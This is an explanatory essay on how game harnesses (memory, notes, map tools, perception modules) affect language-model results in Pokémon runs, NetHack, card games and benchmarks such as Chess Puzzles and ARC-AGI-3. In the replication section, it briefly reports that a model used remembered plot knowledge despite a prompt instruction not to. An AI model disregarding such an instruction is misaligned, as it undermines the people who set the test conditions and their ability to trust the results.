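Claude's pathfinding tool was ordinary software, so Claude only had to choose a destination. Gemini's pathfinder was Gemini itself, prompted in a separate call to simulate a search that checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. It usually found paths of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. It could plan across the whole explored map, while Claude's tool could only reach squares on the screen.

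Zhang doesn't consider the text map cheating, because people build a map in their heads as they play and language models can't yet do so on their own.

### Records in hours, actions and steps

In April 2025, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude. Gemini's counter showed about 68,000 actions, not including roughly the first two days, and Claude's showed about 215,000. Claude had made no major progress for almost 100,000 of its actions.

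Google employees promoted the result, but Zhang warned against treating it as a benchmark because the two models had different tools and received different information. Zhang also changed the harness during the run. For example, Gemini was stuck in a maze in a criminal gang's hideout until Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April.

Gemini finished Blue on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours. A second run, with a fixed harness, began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours. (*SpeedrunBench* (2026), a later test of models on video games, gives the time as 406.5 hours "over two attempts", but that figure is for the second run alone.) The halving of the time can't be attributed to the better harness alone, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a prompt that told it to act as someone who had never played the game.

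OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps. Its harness supplied the character's location, the condition of the team and the colours of the squares, and GPT-5 kept notes, a list of goals and a map it drew itself. Karten and colleagues point out that these projects had no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. GPT-5's 6,470 steps therefore can't be compared with Gemini's more than 100,000 actions.

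### Several models in one harness

A fairer comparison runs different models in the same harness. In spring 2025, an anonymous hobbyist compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 this way, using an extended version of a basic harness that Hershey had released. The hobbyist added coordinates, coloured squares, permanent labels for places on the map and a critic that stepped in when the model seemed stuck. The harness differed between models only in technical details such as data formats.

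All three models had trouble with the first room of the game. They usually walked to the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase, and often spent 50 to 70 actions searching there. On one attempt, o3 went straight to the stairs and quickly reached the laboratory where the player chooses a first creature. It then misjudged the balls containing the creatures to be two squares to the left of their actual position, and based hundreds of actions on that mistake.

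The hobbyist thought Gemini's vision was somewhat better than Claude's, but wasn't convinced that Gemini played meaningfully better in the same harness. Gemini's large lead on Twitch may therefore have come mostly from the labelled trees and other aids. The hobbyist based this judgment on only a few partial runs, and the harness kept changing during them. Repeated full games were too expensive, at about $30 per 2,000 steps.

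Zhang later found a much clearer difference between two models in a race described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models used the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 of Crystal's badges and defeated the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only four badges. Each model played once, but luck is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Because the harness helped both models, the race shows how much better Gemini 3 Pro was with that help but doesn't show what either could do alone.

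### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues tried to separate the model's effect from the harness's systematically, through a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They describe each system by the information it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, how it checks its own actions, and any further training of the model.

In the battling track, one of the competition's two tracks, systems fought each other with teams that were partly hidden from the opponent. The best entries relied on search or reinforcement learning (training a network by trial and error) rather than on language models. A harness still helped weak language models a lot. Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, had an estimated 29% chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the pool when it chose moves directly, and 53% with a harness. But that harness included a search program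 that could look several moves ahead, which accounted for part of the gain.

In the speedrunning track, systems had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. The game kept running while the model generated its reasoning, so slow reasoning lengthened the run. Six of the 22 teams reached all 15 milestones on the route.

| Player | Time to first badge | How it played |
|---|---|---|
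| Best human speedrunner | 18 min | |
| Heatz (first place) | 40 min | Network trained from scripts that a language model had written |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | 1 h 15 min | Reinforcement learning without a language model |
| Average human | 1 h 22 min | |
| Anthonys (third) | 1 h 29 min | Language model with a pathfinding program |
| Deepest (fifth) | 2 h 4 min | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook, notes and a pathfinding program |
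| Organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash | About 2 h 24 min on average | Language model with specialised helpers |
| Organisers' harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min | Same helpers |

Rankings depend on whether they count actions or time. Deepest took 649 actions, the fewest of any finisher. Heatz took 1,608, but its small network acted much faster. Claude's times also reflect both its speed and its decisions, and they varied by a factor of three in the same harness.

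Karten and colleagues also kept the models the same and changed the harness. Without a harness, leading models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. In the programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the models did better but lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions, even with access to the game data and a pathfinding tool. The same models succeeded in the organisers' harness.

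The organisers' harness added a knowledge base, a record of recent actions and several helpers. One helper checked whether the system had really reached an objective. Another helped when the character was stuck, partly by consulting true map data from the game. The experiment therefore shows that access to the current position and a pathfinder isn't enough, but finding out which additions made the difference would take further tests, such as switching them off one at a time.

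Gemini's harness already had a critic in June 2025, before the competition opened, so Karten and colleagues are wrong to include Gemini when they say that the earlier Twitch systems had no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions.

The organisers let their system consult Pokémon wikis, but removed access because it sometimes found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game.

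### When the notes are wrong

A harness can read the character's position from the game, so if the model gets it wrong, the next prompt corrects it. The game's memory doesn't record why a plan failed or what to try next, so the model has to write those notes itself. If a note is false, it is included as fact in every later call.

*Gemini 2.5* describes such an error. In Blue, thirsty guards block the roads into a city until the player gives one of them a drink. In the FireRed remake, the player has to bring them tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini still concluded several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information spreads through the model's goals and summaries, which can take a very long time to undo. Telling Gemini to play as a complete newcomer seems to have reduced these errors in the second run.

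Exploration can't easily disprove a note like this, because the tea could exist even if the model hasn't found it yet. Other notes keep the model from running the test that would show they are wrong. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze describes an early trial in which a small model wrote that all movement directions fail. The model trusted this note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run.

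Notes can also give wrong ideas more space than right ones. Viewers of the Claude stream noticed that while Claude was stuck, it kept writing down its mistaken theories. Once it found the solution, which then seemed easy, it wrote one note or none. Karten and colleagues saw Claude models follow false information for long periods, while GPT models tended to stick with poor plans for hours or days.

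A second model call can catch some of these errors, but it may make the same ones. The hobbyist's critic helped more often than it hurt, but it sometimes repeated a false claim from the main conversation. After the failed trial, qingze added a rule to treat notes as guesses and test them against the screen. Deepest kept notes for only the last ten turns. This limits how long a false note can mislead the model, but it also deletes true notes, a loss that would matter more in a full game than on the way to the first badge.

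### From helper tools to screenshots

Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, even with data from the game's memory and a navigation tool. Over the following year, Hershey's harness lost its critic and many of its hints about the picture. By the time Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, the harness had also gained two tools, one for zooming in on the screen and one for saving pieces of screenshots for reference.

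Newer Claude models also got better at using the same kind of memory. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, including one on lessons from its failures.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced on the launch page for Claude Fable 5 that the model had beaten FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model received raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. It therefore didn't need most of the early aids in the table above to beat this game.

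The page doesn't specify what memory Fable 5 had during the run. It mentions files where the model could store notes, but only for the card game Slay the Spire. Anthropic also hasn't published the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

The model almost certainly had some form of memory. In qingze's own test, each turn added about 1,000 tokens to the history, so even a million-token context would have filled up well before the first badge. The harness must have condensed or discarded older turns, and Anthropic's usual methods for long tasks are summaries and files of notes. "Vision-only" describes how the model got information about the game and doesn't mean it played without a written record.

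### A partial replication

In July 2026, qingze tried to reproduce the result with a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the older history. Fable 5 won the first badge on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. It had reached the next route when the test ended after 2,000 turns.

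Some problems need little memory. Early on, a ledge blocked the character. Fable 5 found a gap and noted that the character can cross ledges only downward. The note remained after dozens of summaries, and ledges caused no further trouble in that game.

qingze estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum. The estimate assumes that a person needs 25 hours, and that 2,000 turns moved the game's clock forward by 19 minutes. Those figures actually imply about 158,000 turns and $5,800, though progress per minute of game time may differ a lot between a person and a model. The clock also suggests that the game stood still while Fable 5 was thinking, because the session lasted nearly seven hours. qingze describes the game as running in real time, which would have been a harder test.

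### The map in the model's training

The replication also showed that a model can draw on knowledge from its training, which no harness controls. On turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes which creature its rival would choose, which town to visit next and that it would have to collect a parcel there. It didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. It had learned the plot in training and used it despite an instruction in the prompt not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon games.

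Such knowledge can replace part of the missing state. A model that remembers what lies north of the first town needs a less detailed map, and one that knows its next task needs fewer notes. But the knowledge has to match the game being played. Remembering the tea would help a model in FireRed, while in Blue it made Gemini waste many hours.

qingze also ran Fable 5 in the same harness on Pokémon Crystal. The model knew the name of the next town and understood how ledges work, but in 763 turns and three fresh starts it never got across the first route. In FireRed, it had crossed the first route in both directions by turn 278. qingze concludes that Fable 5 plays well where it remembers the game in detail. That is plausible, but Crystal's first route may be harder to navigate, and each game had only one short test. A version of FireRed with its towns and routes rearranged would be a better test,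 because the remembered map would be wrong while the pictures and rules stayed the same.

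## Stored notes switched on and off in controlled tests

The Pokémon runs don't show how much the notes helped, because the harnesses usually changed several things at once. Since 2025, several research groups have kept the model and the task fixed and varied what the harness stores, using puzzle games, card games, survival games, programming and office work. The results depend heavily on what the harness stores and who writes it.

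### Breaking a loop

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, tested six models on four games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Tetris, falling shapes have to fill rows. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles so that equal ones merge, and in Candy Crush, the player swaps neighbouring sweets to line up matches. The harness had two modules that the researchers could switch on separately:

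- The perception module describes the screen in text. For these games, it can read the objects and their coordinates directly from the game's program.
- The memory module adds the most recent states and actions to the prompt. It also asks the model to reflect on its last action by comparing the current state with earlier ones.

The table shows the average score of the six models, each of which played three games per setting.

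| Game | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Tetris | 13.2 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| 2048 | 84.2 | 108.0 | 93.8 | 112.0 | 100.4 |
| Candy Crush | 87.1 | 129.4 | 148.0 | 294.9 | 116.5 |

(The Tetris average for both modules uses GPT-4o's score of 14.0 from the paper's main comparison. The breakdown by module gives 106.7, which is GPT-4o's score in 2048 and evidently a misprint.)

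Perception improved scores in Sokoban and Tetris, where a player has to know exactly where things are, while memory alone had almost no effect. In 2048, memory helped more than perception, but only the models that had scored below random play gained from it. Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rose from 45–70 points to 98–107, about the same as random play. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already scored above 110, did slightly worse with memory.

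Memory may have improved results in 2048 by stopping the weaker models from repeating moves that did nothing. This is a simpler explanation than that of Zhang and colleagues, who take the gains as a sign that memory matters for long-term planning. The rules of 2048 depend only on the current board, so past moves add no information about the state of the game. But if a model tries to slide the tiles in a direction in which none can move, the board stays the same. Without a history, the model then gets the same input again and is likely to give the same answer. A record of the last few moves shows that this one has just failed. A random player doesn't need the record, because it soon picks another direction.

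The Candy Crush results are harder to interpret. The researchers list it as a game where memory is crucial, but perception alone raised the average score slightly more than memory alone did. With memory only, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 187 points over three games, with a standard deviation of 152. Only the gain from using both modules together is large compared with that standard deviation.

### The same action whatever the cards

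Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) measured this kind of repetition directly in *Instrumenting Failure*. They had three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo) play five small games with hidden information. The games were two simplified forms of poker (Kuhn and Leduc), the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces.

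The researchers grouped decisions in which a model had the same seat and the same legal actions. They called a group's decisions state-blind if the prompts differed, for example because the model held different cards, but the model always chose the same action. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, all of OLMo's decisions were state-blind, so it made the same choice whichever card it held. Sometimes a constant action is correct, so the researchers compared the models with a near-optimal strategy. The model never varied its action in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which that strategy did.

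The harness first gave the models no information from earlier hands, then a one-line running summary, then the summary plus a transcript of recent hands. For each model and game, the test measured the share of decisions in which the action was constant. In two of the 15 model-game combinations, the share started at zero and couldn't fall. Of the other 13, memory lowered the share in nine and raised it slightly in one.

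| Model and game | No memory | Summary | Summary and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Kuhn poker | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| Mistral, Leduc poker | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Mistral, Liar's Dice | 62% | 66% | 0% |
| OLMo, Leduc poker | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| OLMo, Dark Hex | 53% | 79% | 27% |

The fourth row counts as one of the nine reductions, although the share fell by only about one percentage point. The last row shows the marginal increase, which occurred with the summary but not with the transcript. Most of the large reductions occurred only with the transcript.

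In a separate call, the models also gave a probability for each possible hidden state, such as each card the opponent might hold. Kingston and colleagues compared these beliefs with the probabilities that would be correct if the opponent played the near-optimal strategy. They measured the error as the amount of probability that would have to move between states to correct the belief. If a jack and a king are equally likely and the model assigns them 75% and 25%, the error is 0.25.

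Without memory, the models' average distance was between 0.25 and 0.29. A player who repeated the odds from the deal and ignored the betting would have done better, at 0.17 to 0.18. With the transcript, the models' distances grew to between 0.30 and 0.36. Part of this increase could come from the scoring method, because a model that had learned from the transcript that its opponent always bets would score worse for using that knowledge. But the researchers also tested whether the models' play improved over successive hands, and all 30 results were inconclusive.

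The drop in constant actions may have little to do with the content of the memory. In the main experiment, the models always chose their most likely reply, so identical prompts produced identical actions. Any added text might have changed a model's reply, and the researchers didn't test the same amount of irrelevant text. When they repeated the experiment with a little randomness in the models' choices, memory lowered the constant share in only four combinations instead of nine. With this randomness, OLMo's state-blind decisions in Kuhn poker fell from 100% to zero even without memory. Zhang and colleagues' gains in the game 2048 have the same weakness, because a changing record of moves also makes each prompt different from the last.

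### A guided summary or the full conversation

A model that never sees past moves is easy to outperform. In long tasks, developers more often have to choose between a full history and a shortened one. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores nine floors, gathers resources and prepares for the dangers ahead.

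Their Basic harness sends the instructions and the conversation history on every turn. The Guided Memory harness instead sends a compact record of plans, landmarks and recent actions, along with advice for the current floor. Separate model calls keep the record up to date. The researchers ran each of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) five times in each harness. At the high reasoning setting, Guided Memory helped Terra and slightly helped Sol, but Luna did better with Basic.

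The difference was clearest when Sol reasoned for longer. With Basic, its score levelled off at around 11% of the maximum reward, but with Guided Memory it reached 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning helps Sol use the richer memory and guidance. The advice for each floor may account for some or all of the gain, because no test included the summary without the advice.

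The way the harness showed the current situation mattered more than its memory, because stored notes are of limited use to a model that can't read the current situation. With Guided Memory at the high setting, Sol scored 11.4% when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it saw pictures and 0.3% with Craftax's original text description. Zhang and colleagues' perception module had a similar effect in Sokoban.

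### Notes and files in software work

Programming and office tasks can also run too long to fit in a model's context, but they often depend on exact details, such as a file name or an error message. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules of a harness as plain text for a model to carry out, which let them add one module at a time. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on two benchmarks. The base system solved 73.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real problems in open-source software, and 44.4% of those in OSWorld, which involve using ordinary desktop programs.

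| Module | What the text tells the model to do | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context compression | Replace older conversation with a summary of goals, decisions, failures and next steps | −1.0 | −8.3 |
| Free-form notes | Keep a file of facts, decisions and open problems under fixed headings | −2.8 | +5.6 |
| State in files | Save every instruction, reply and result under a known name, with a log and an index | gain | gain |
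| Verifier | Have a separate agent check the answer without repairing it | +0.2 | +8.4 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each kind of memory preserves. Summaries and notes easily lose details that later actions depend on. A file keeps the exact text, and the model can reopen it because it knows where the file is. On this account, the loss on SWE-bench occurred because notes were a poor substitute for the original material. Notes may also have added little because the edited program files already record what the agent has done.

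In their explanation, the verifier helps only if it applies the same standard as the benchmark. In an earlier round of tests, a verifier approved a change to the mathematics library SymPy that the official tests rejected. A harness that relies on such a verifier accepts a faulty answer and stops work.

In one case from that earlier round, files seem to have changed how the agent worked. Pan and colleagues rewrote OS-Symphony, an existing OSWorld harness, from code into text, and its success rate rose from 30.4% to 47.2%. The original often stopped when the screen looked right, while the rewritten version more often saved a result, reopened it and checked it before finishing. The rewritten version also switched more readily from mouse clicks to typed commands and direct file edits, so the gain can't be attributed to the stored state alone.

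### Differences of two or three tasks

Most of the effects in the table are too small to establish that a module helps or hurts. The OSWorld percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 tasks, the number in the paper's first version. A gain of 5.6 points is then two more tasks solved, and 8.4 points is three. If a module had no effect, a task whose result changed would be as likely to go from success to failure as from failure to success, so three changed tasks would all change in the same direction a quarter of the time. At least six tasks would have to change, all in the same direction, for that probability to fall below 5%, and six tasks is a difference of about 17 points.

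The SWE-bench scores are consistent with a run on the full set of 500 tasks, so the verifier's 0.2-point gain amounts to one task and the 2.8-point loss from free-form notes to 14. In the first version of the paper, 8–12% of coding tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse when the researchers removed part of a harness. At that rate, chance would often produce net differences of up to 2.5 or 3 points on 500 tasks. The loss from free-form notes is therefore borderline, and the verifier's gain is not evidence of an effect.

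In the first version, Pan and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5.4 on 125 coding tasks and the 36 OSWorld tasks, and the verifier lowered the scores by 0.8 and 8.4 points. In the revised version, it raised the OSWorld score by 8.4 points. A verifier could help a small model and hurt a large one, but a change of three OSWorld tasks in either direction could easily be due to chance.

Storing state in files has the most consistent record, with gains on both benchmarks in both versions. If it made no difference, four gains out of four would still happen by chance about once in 16 times. In the first version, the gains were two more tasks on each benchmark, and the researchers thought files mainly made the agent's work easier to check and hand over.

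### A map that the program keeps

In all of these software tests, the model decided what to write, even when it wrote to files. A program can keep the record instead, as a chess harness does with the board. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) built such a system, CodeHack, for the game NetHack. The player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, with a layout that changes every game.

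After every step, CodeHack updates a map of each level the character has visited, including explored squares, doors and known traps. It also keeps a sorted list of the character's possessions. The model receives summaries of this record along with its last five turns. It can act through single game commands, 78 ready-made skills, or both. A skill is a short program that reads the record and makes many moves in a row. For example, `goto_room` uses the stored map to walk to another room. If the character loses health or a new enemy comes within reach, CodeHack interrupts the skill and returns control to the model.

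These are the averages over 14 models:

| | Single commands | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level reached | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Estimated progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% with single commands. All three settings used the same stored map and inventory, so the comparison measures the effect of the skills but not whether the stored information helped.

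The models in the single-command column had an accurate summary of the map and their possessions, but they seldom got past the first level. The same record was much more useful to code that could act on it directly. The skills also contain their designers' knowledge of NetHack, such as how to fight in a narrow passage, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

Ready-made code, like the stored record, covers only what its programmers foresaw. In one game, a guard in a vault demanded that the character drop its gold, and none of the ready-made skills did that. GPT-5 made several useless calls before it dropped the gold with single commands and walked out.

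### What each form of memory loses

The forms of memory in these tests differ in what they leave out, who writes them and what happens when they are wrong.

| Form | Who writes it | What it loses | How an error gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The harness copies it | Nothing, until the harness has to cut it off | The events are accurate; the model's old mistakes stay in the text unless it recognises them |
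| Summary | The model, at set intervals | Details that didn't seem important at the time | From the original text, if the harness kept it |
| Free notes | The model, when it chooses | Whatever the model didn't think to write down | The model has to doubt the note and test it |
| Files with a log and index | The model, under fixed rules | Little of what the rules cover, but the model has to open the right file | By comparing the saved files with each other and with the real result |
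| Record kept by code | A program, after every step | Every kind of fact its programmers left out | New observations replace outdated entries; a programmer has to fix faulty code |

The raw history is the safest record but the hardest to use, much like a list of chess moves. It can still help when the harness already shows the current situation. In chess, for example, including past moves reduced blunders. The main problem is length, because the harness eventually has to drop or shorten something.

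Summaries and free notes are compact because the model has already selected what to keep. That selection also makes errors hard to notice, as with the false notes in Pokémon, and fixed headings don't prevent this. Pan and colleagues told their model to mark outdated notes instead of overwriting them, which helps only after the model has detected that a note is wrong.

Code can update stored notes even when the model misses a change. If CodeHack's map shows a door as closed and the next observation shows it open, the program can correct the entry. But as in Pokémon, the model usually has to supply the reason an attempt failed.

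A harness can combine these forms, for example by giving the model a summary and keeping the full record in files. Pan and colleagues' compression module did this by instructing the model to save the exact details first, list the file names in the summary, and then check that the next step was still clear. Scores still fell on both benchmarks, by about five coding tasks and three OSWorld tasks. These losses are small enough to be chance, but they may also have occurred because a model opens a saved file only if it detects that the summary has left something out.

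## How benchmarks decide how much help to allow

Benchmark organisers have to choose which of these aids to allow before they test any model, and their choice determines what the score means. A chess rating, for example, reflects how well a model can work out the legal moves only if the prompt doesn't list them. Game Arena, Chess Puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 each set different limits on these aids.

### Game Arena

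In Game Arena, which Google and Kaggle opened in August 2025, language models play chess and other games against one another. A program called OpenSpiel tracks the state of the board. According to *Game Arena*, the project's documentation, each prompt contains at least the position and the name of the player to move. The position is in FEN by default, and the harness can add the past moves and the legal moves.

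Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness*, a guide to writing harnesses for all its games, tells programmers to include the past moves in the prompt but leave out the legal ones. A list of legal moves would lengthen the prompt, encourage models to pick from it mechanically and make some games trivial. If a player can't derive the legal moves from what it sees, the prompt should list whatever the player can't infer. The model still has to work out the legal moves itself. In chess, a FEN record gives it enough information to do so.

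After an illegal move, the harness prompts the model with the rejected move and a request for a legal one, again without listing the legal moves. By default, a model gets two attempts per turn in total, but each game's harness can change this number. Illegal moves still caused most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess contest.

A harness can also play a move the model never chose. When a reply lacks a proper final answer, some harnesses search the model's reasoning for anything that looks like a move, and often find an option the model considered and rejected. Kaggle counted 7,477 such substitutions in one game's archive, affecting 74% of the matches. The guide now forbids these searches, although its closing checklist still includes one as a last resort.

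Every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. A hundred matches are enough to measure the score between two models to within about 10 percentage points. In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* listed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of the chess ratings.

### Chess Puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests single moves instead of whole games. Each of its 100 positions has one best move, according to Stockfish. A program generated the positions from simulated games, so models can't have seen them in published puzzle collections. The model receives each position as a FEN record and has no tools for viewing the board or listing moves. It answers with a starting square and an ending square. The answer must match Stockfish's move exactly, so an illegal move scores the same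 as a legal second-best one.

In October 2026, Epoch released version 2 with a new harness, after an audit by Generality Labs, an organisation that reviews benchmarks. The auditors approved the benchmark but found that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens without submitting a move. Version 1 scored these cases as wrong answers, so it partly measured whether a model finished before running out of tokens.

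The new harness gives the model one million tokens per puzzle and shows it how many remain. If a reply reaches the model's own length limit, or stops before the model has submitted a move, the harness prompts it to continue. A model that uses all its tokens must answer immediately, at its lowest reasoning effort. These prompts contain no information about chess, but they can turn a missing answer into a correct one.

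The auditors also found that token budgets had varied within a single version of the benchmark. Epoch re-ran every model it could and got scores broadly similar to the old ones. The old and new scores aren't exactly comparable, so Epoch no longer shows the version 1 results. The best model had scored below 40% when Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025.

For comparison, five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, without an engine or AI.

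| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 min |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 min |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 min |
| 1700 | 47% (of 19) | 6.5 min |

This baseline is rough. A player who gets 15 of 20 puzzles right could have a true success rate from about 53% to 89%, and players' scores don't closely follow their ratings. The sample was also harder than the full set, since AI models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on it, so a model that scores 75% on all 100 puzzles has probably not quite matched the two best players.

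### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At first, the official leaderboard gave all models the same system prompt and allowed no custom harnesses. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a harness for a particular game. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

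OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness withheld ordinary features of its models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations (compaction). Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

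ARC Prize now has two harnesses and reports their results separately. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses each provider's own methods of managing context, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Extra tools, such as code execution, are off unless the published configuration declares them.

| Model and reasoning effort | Harness | Score | Cost |
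|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the Standard result for Astra, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the other figures. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of a new model and a new harness. In the Standard harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37 points, despite a lower reasoning setting.

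Most of that gain more likely came from the adapter preserving more of the conversation, including past actions and their results, than from retained reasoning. The Standard harness relied on the model's own notes instead. With reasoning switched off, the model should have had little or no hidden reasoning to retain, yet it still scored 96.7%. Testing each feature separately would settle this. When the model solved the same game with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, as one would expect if it had less to work out again.

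ARC Prize lists custom harnesses separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores on the public games. A harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2% for $2,912, and another scored 100% for $2,986. Several of the best entries have the model write a simulator of each game and plan with it, much like the code world models for board and card games. The entries may use different models, and developers can study the public games in advance, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the harness.

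### One model rated 2201 and 1149

Bhaskar and colleagues, who built the chess system QUEEN, rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay signed "Claude.ai", reports a rating of 1149 for the same model. The essay takes that figure from the leaderboard of a website also called ChessBench, and gives few details of how the site tests models.

A different leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, provides a useful third measurement.

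| | QUEEN's tests | ChessBench, according to the essay | Lichess Classical leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating | 2201 | 1149 | 2178 |
| Scale | Lichess | Its own | Lichess Classical |
| Opponents | Eight engines rated 1978–2865 | Not given | Engines with fixed ratings, and other models |
| Reasoning effort | High | Not given | High |
| Input | Current and earlier FEN records | Not given | FEN, a text drawing, past moves and the model's earlier reasoning |
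| Illegal moves | Not given | Apparently lose the game | One retry; a second illegal move loses |
| Games | 32 | Not given | 18 |

The two ratings on Lichess scales are only 23 points apart, although each has a margin of error of at least 160 points. The same model has ratings of 1511 and 1874 on two other leaderboards, bringing its total to five chess ratings that span more than 1,000 points.

The choice of scale explains a small part of the gap, roughly 140 points if ChessBench's scale resembles FIDE's. The Lichess Classical leaderboard's 2178 corresponds to about 2040 on FIDE's scale, by the leaderboard's own estimate.

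Reasoning effort could matter far more. On the Lichess Classical leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2037 at medium effort, 141 points lower than at high effort. But its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, was rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium. If ChessBench ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low setting, that might explain the whole difference.

Illegal moves are another possible cause. ChessBench multiplies a model's share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal move, and calls the result coherence. Gemini's coherence was 0.810. Neither share can exceed 1, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, a coherence of 0.810 corresponds to a legal-move rate of about 99.5%. On the Lichess Classical leaderboard, Gemini's first attempts at medium effort were also legal 99.5% of the time. It may therefore have made illegal moves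 about equally often in both tests but been penalized more heavily for them on ChessBench.

How much illegal moves lower a model's rating depends on its opponents. Suppose an illegal move loses the game at once, and this happens in 19% of games. Against equal opponents, the model's score would fall from 50% to 40.5%, which lowers its rating by about 67 points. Against much weaker opponents, it could score at most 81%, which the Elo formula translates into a lead of about 250 points. A model with a true strength of 2201 that played only opponents rated 900 would therefore be rated about 1150. ChessBench's actual opponents may have been stronger, but the example shows that a strict rule on illegal moves could produce the gap even if the legal moves were equally good.

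The close match between Gemini's two Lichess ratings may also be partly luck. At high effort, Bhaskar and colleagues rated GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and GPT-5.6-Luna at 1822, while the Lichess Classical leaderboard lists them at 1587 and 735. Luna's gap is larger than the one between Gemini's ratings of 2201 and 1149. The prompts may have led to different amounts of reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues asked for a detailed analysis with candidate moves and variations, and a game with Sol often cost them more than $15. The leaderboard's prompt requires only a move, and the recorded cost for Sol is about $1.20 per game, although some usage data are missing.

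Either low effort or a strict rule on illegal moves could account for most of the 1,052-point gap. Measuring how much each contributed would require knowing ChessBench's settings or running new games that change only one setting at a time.
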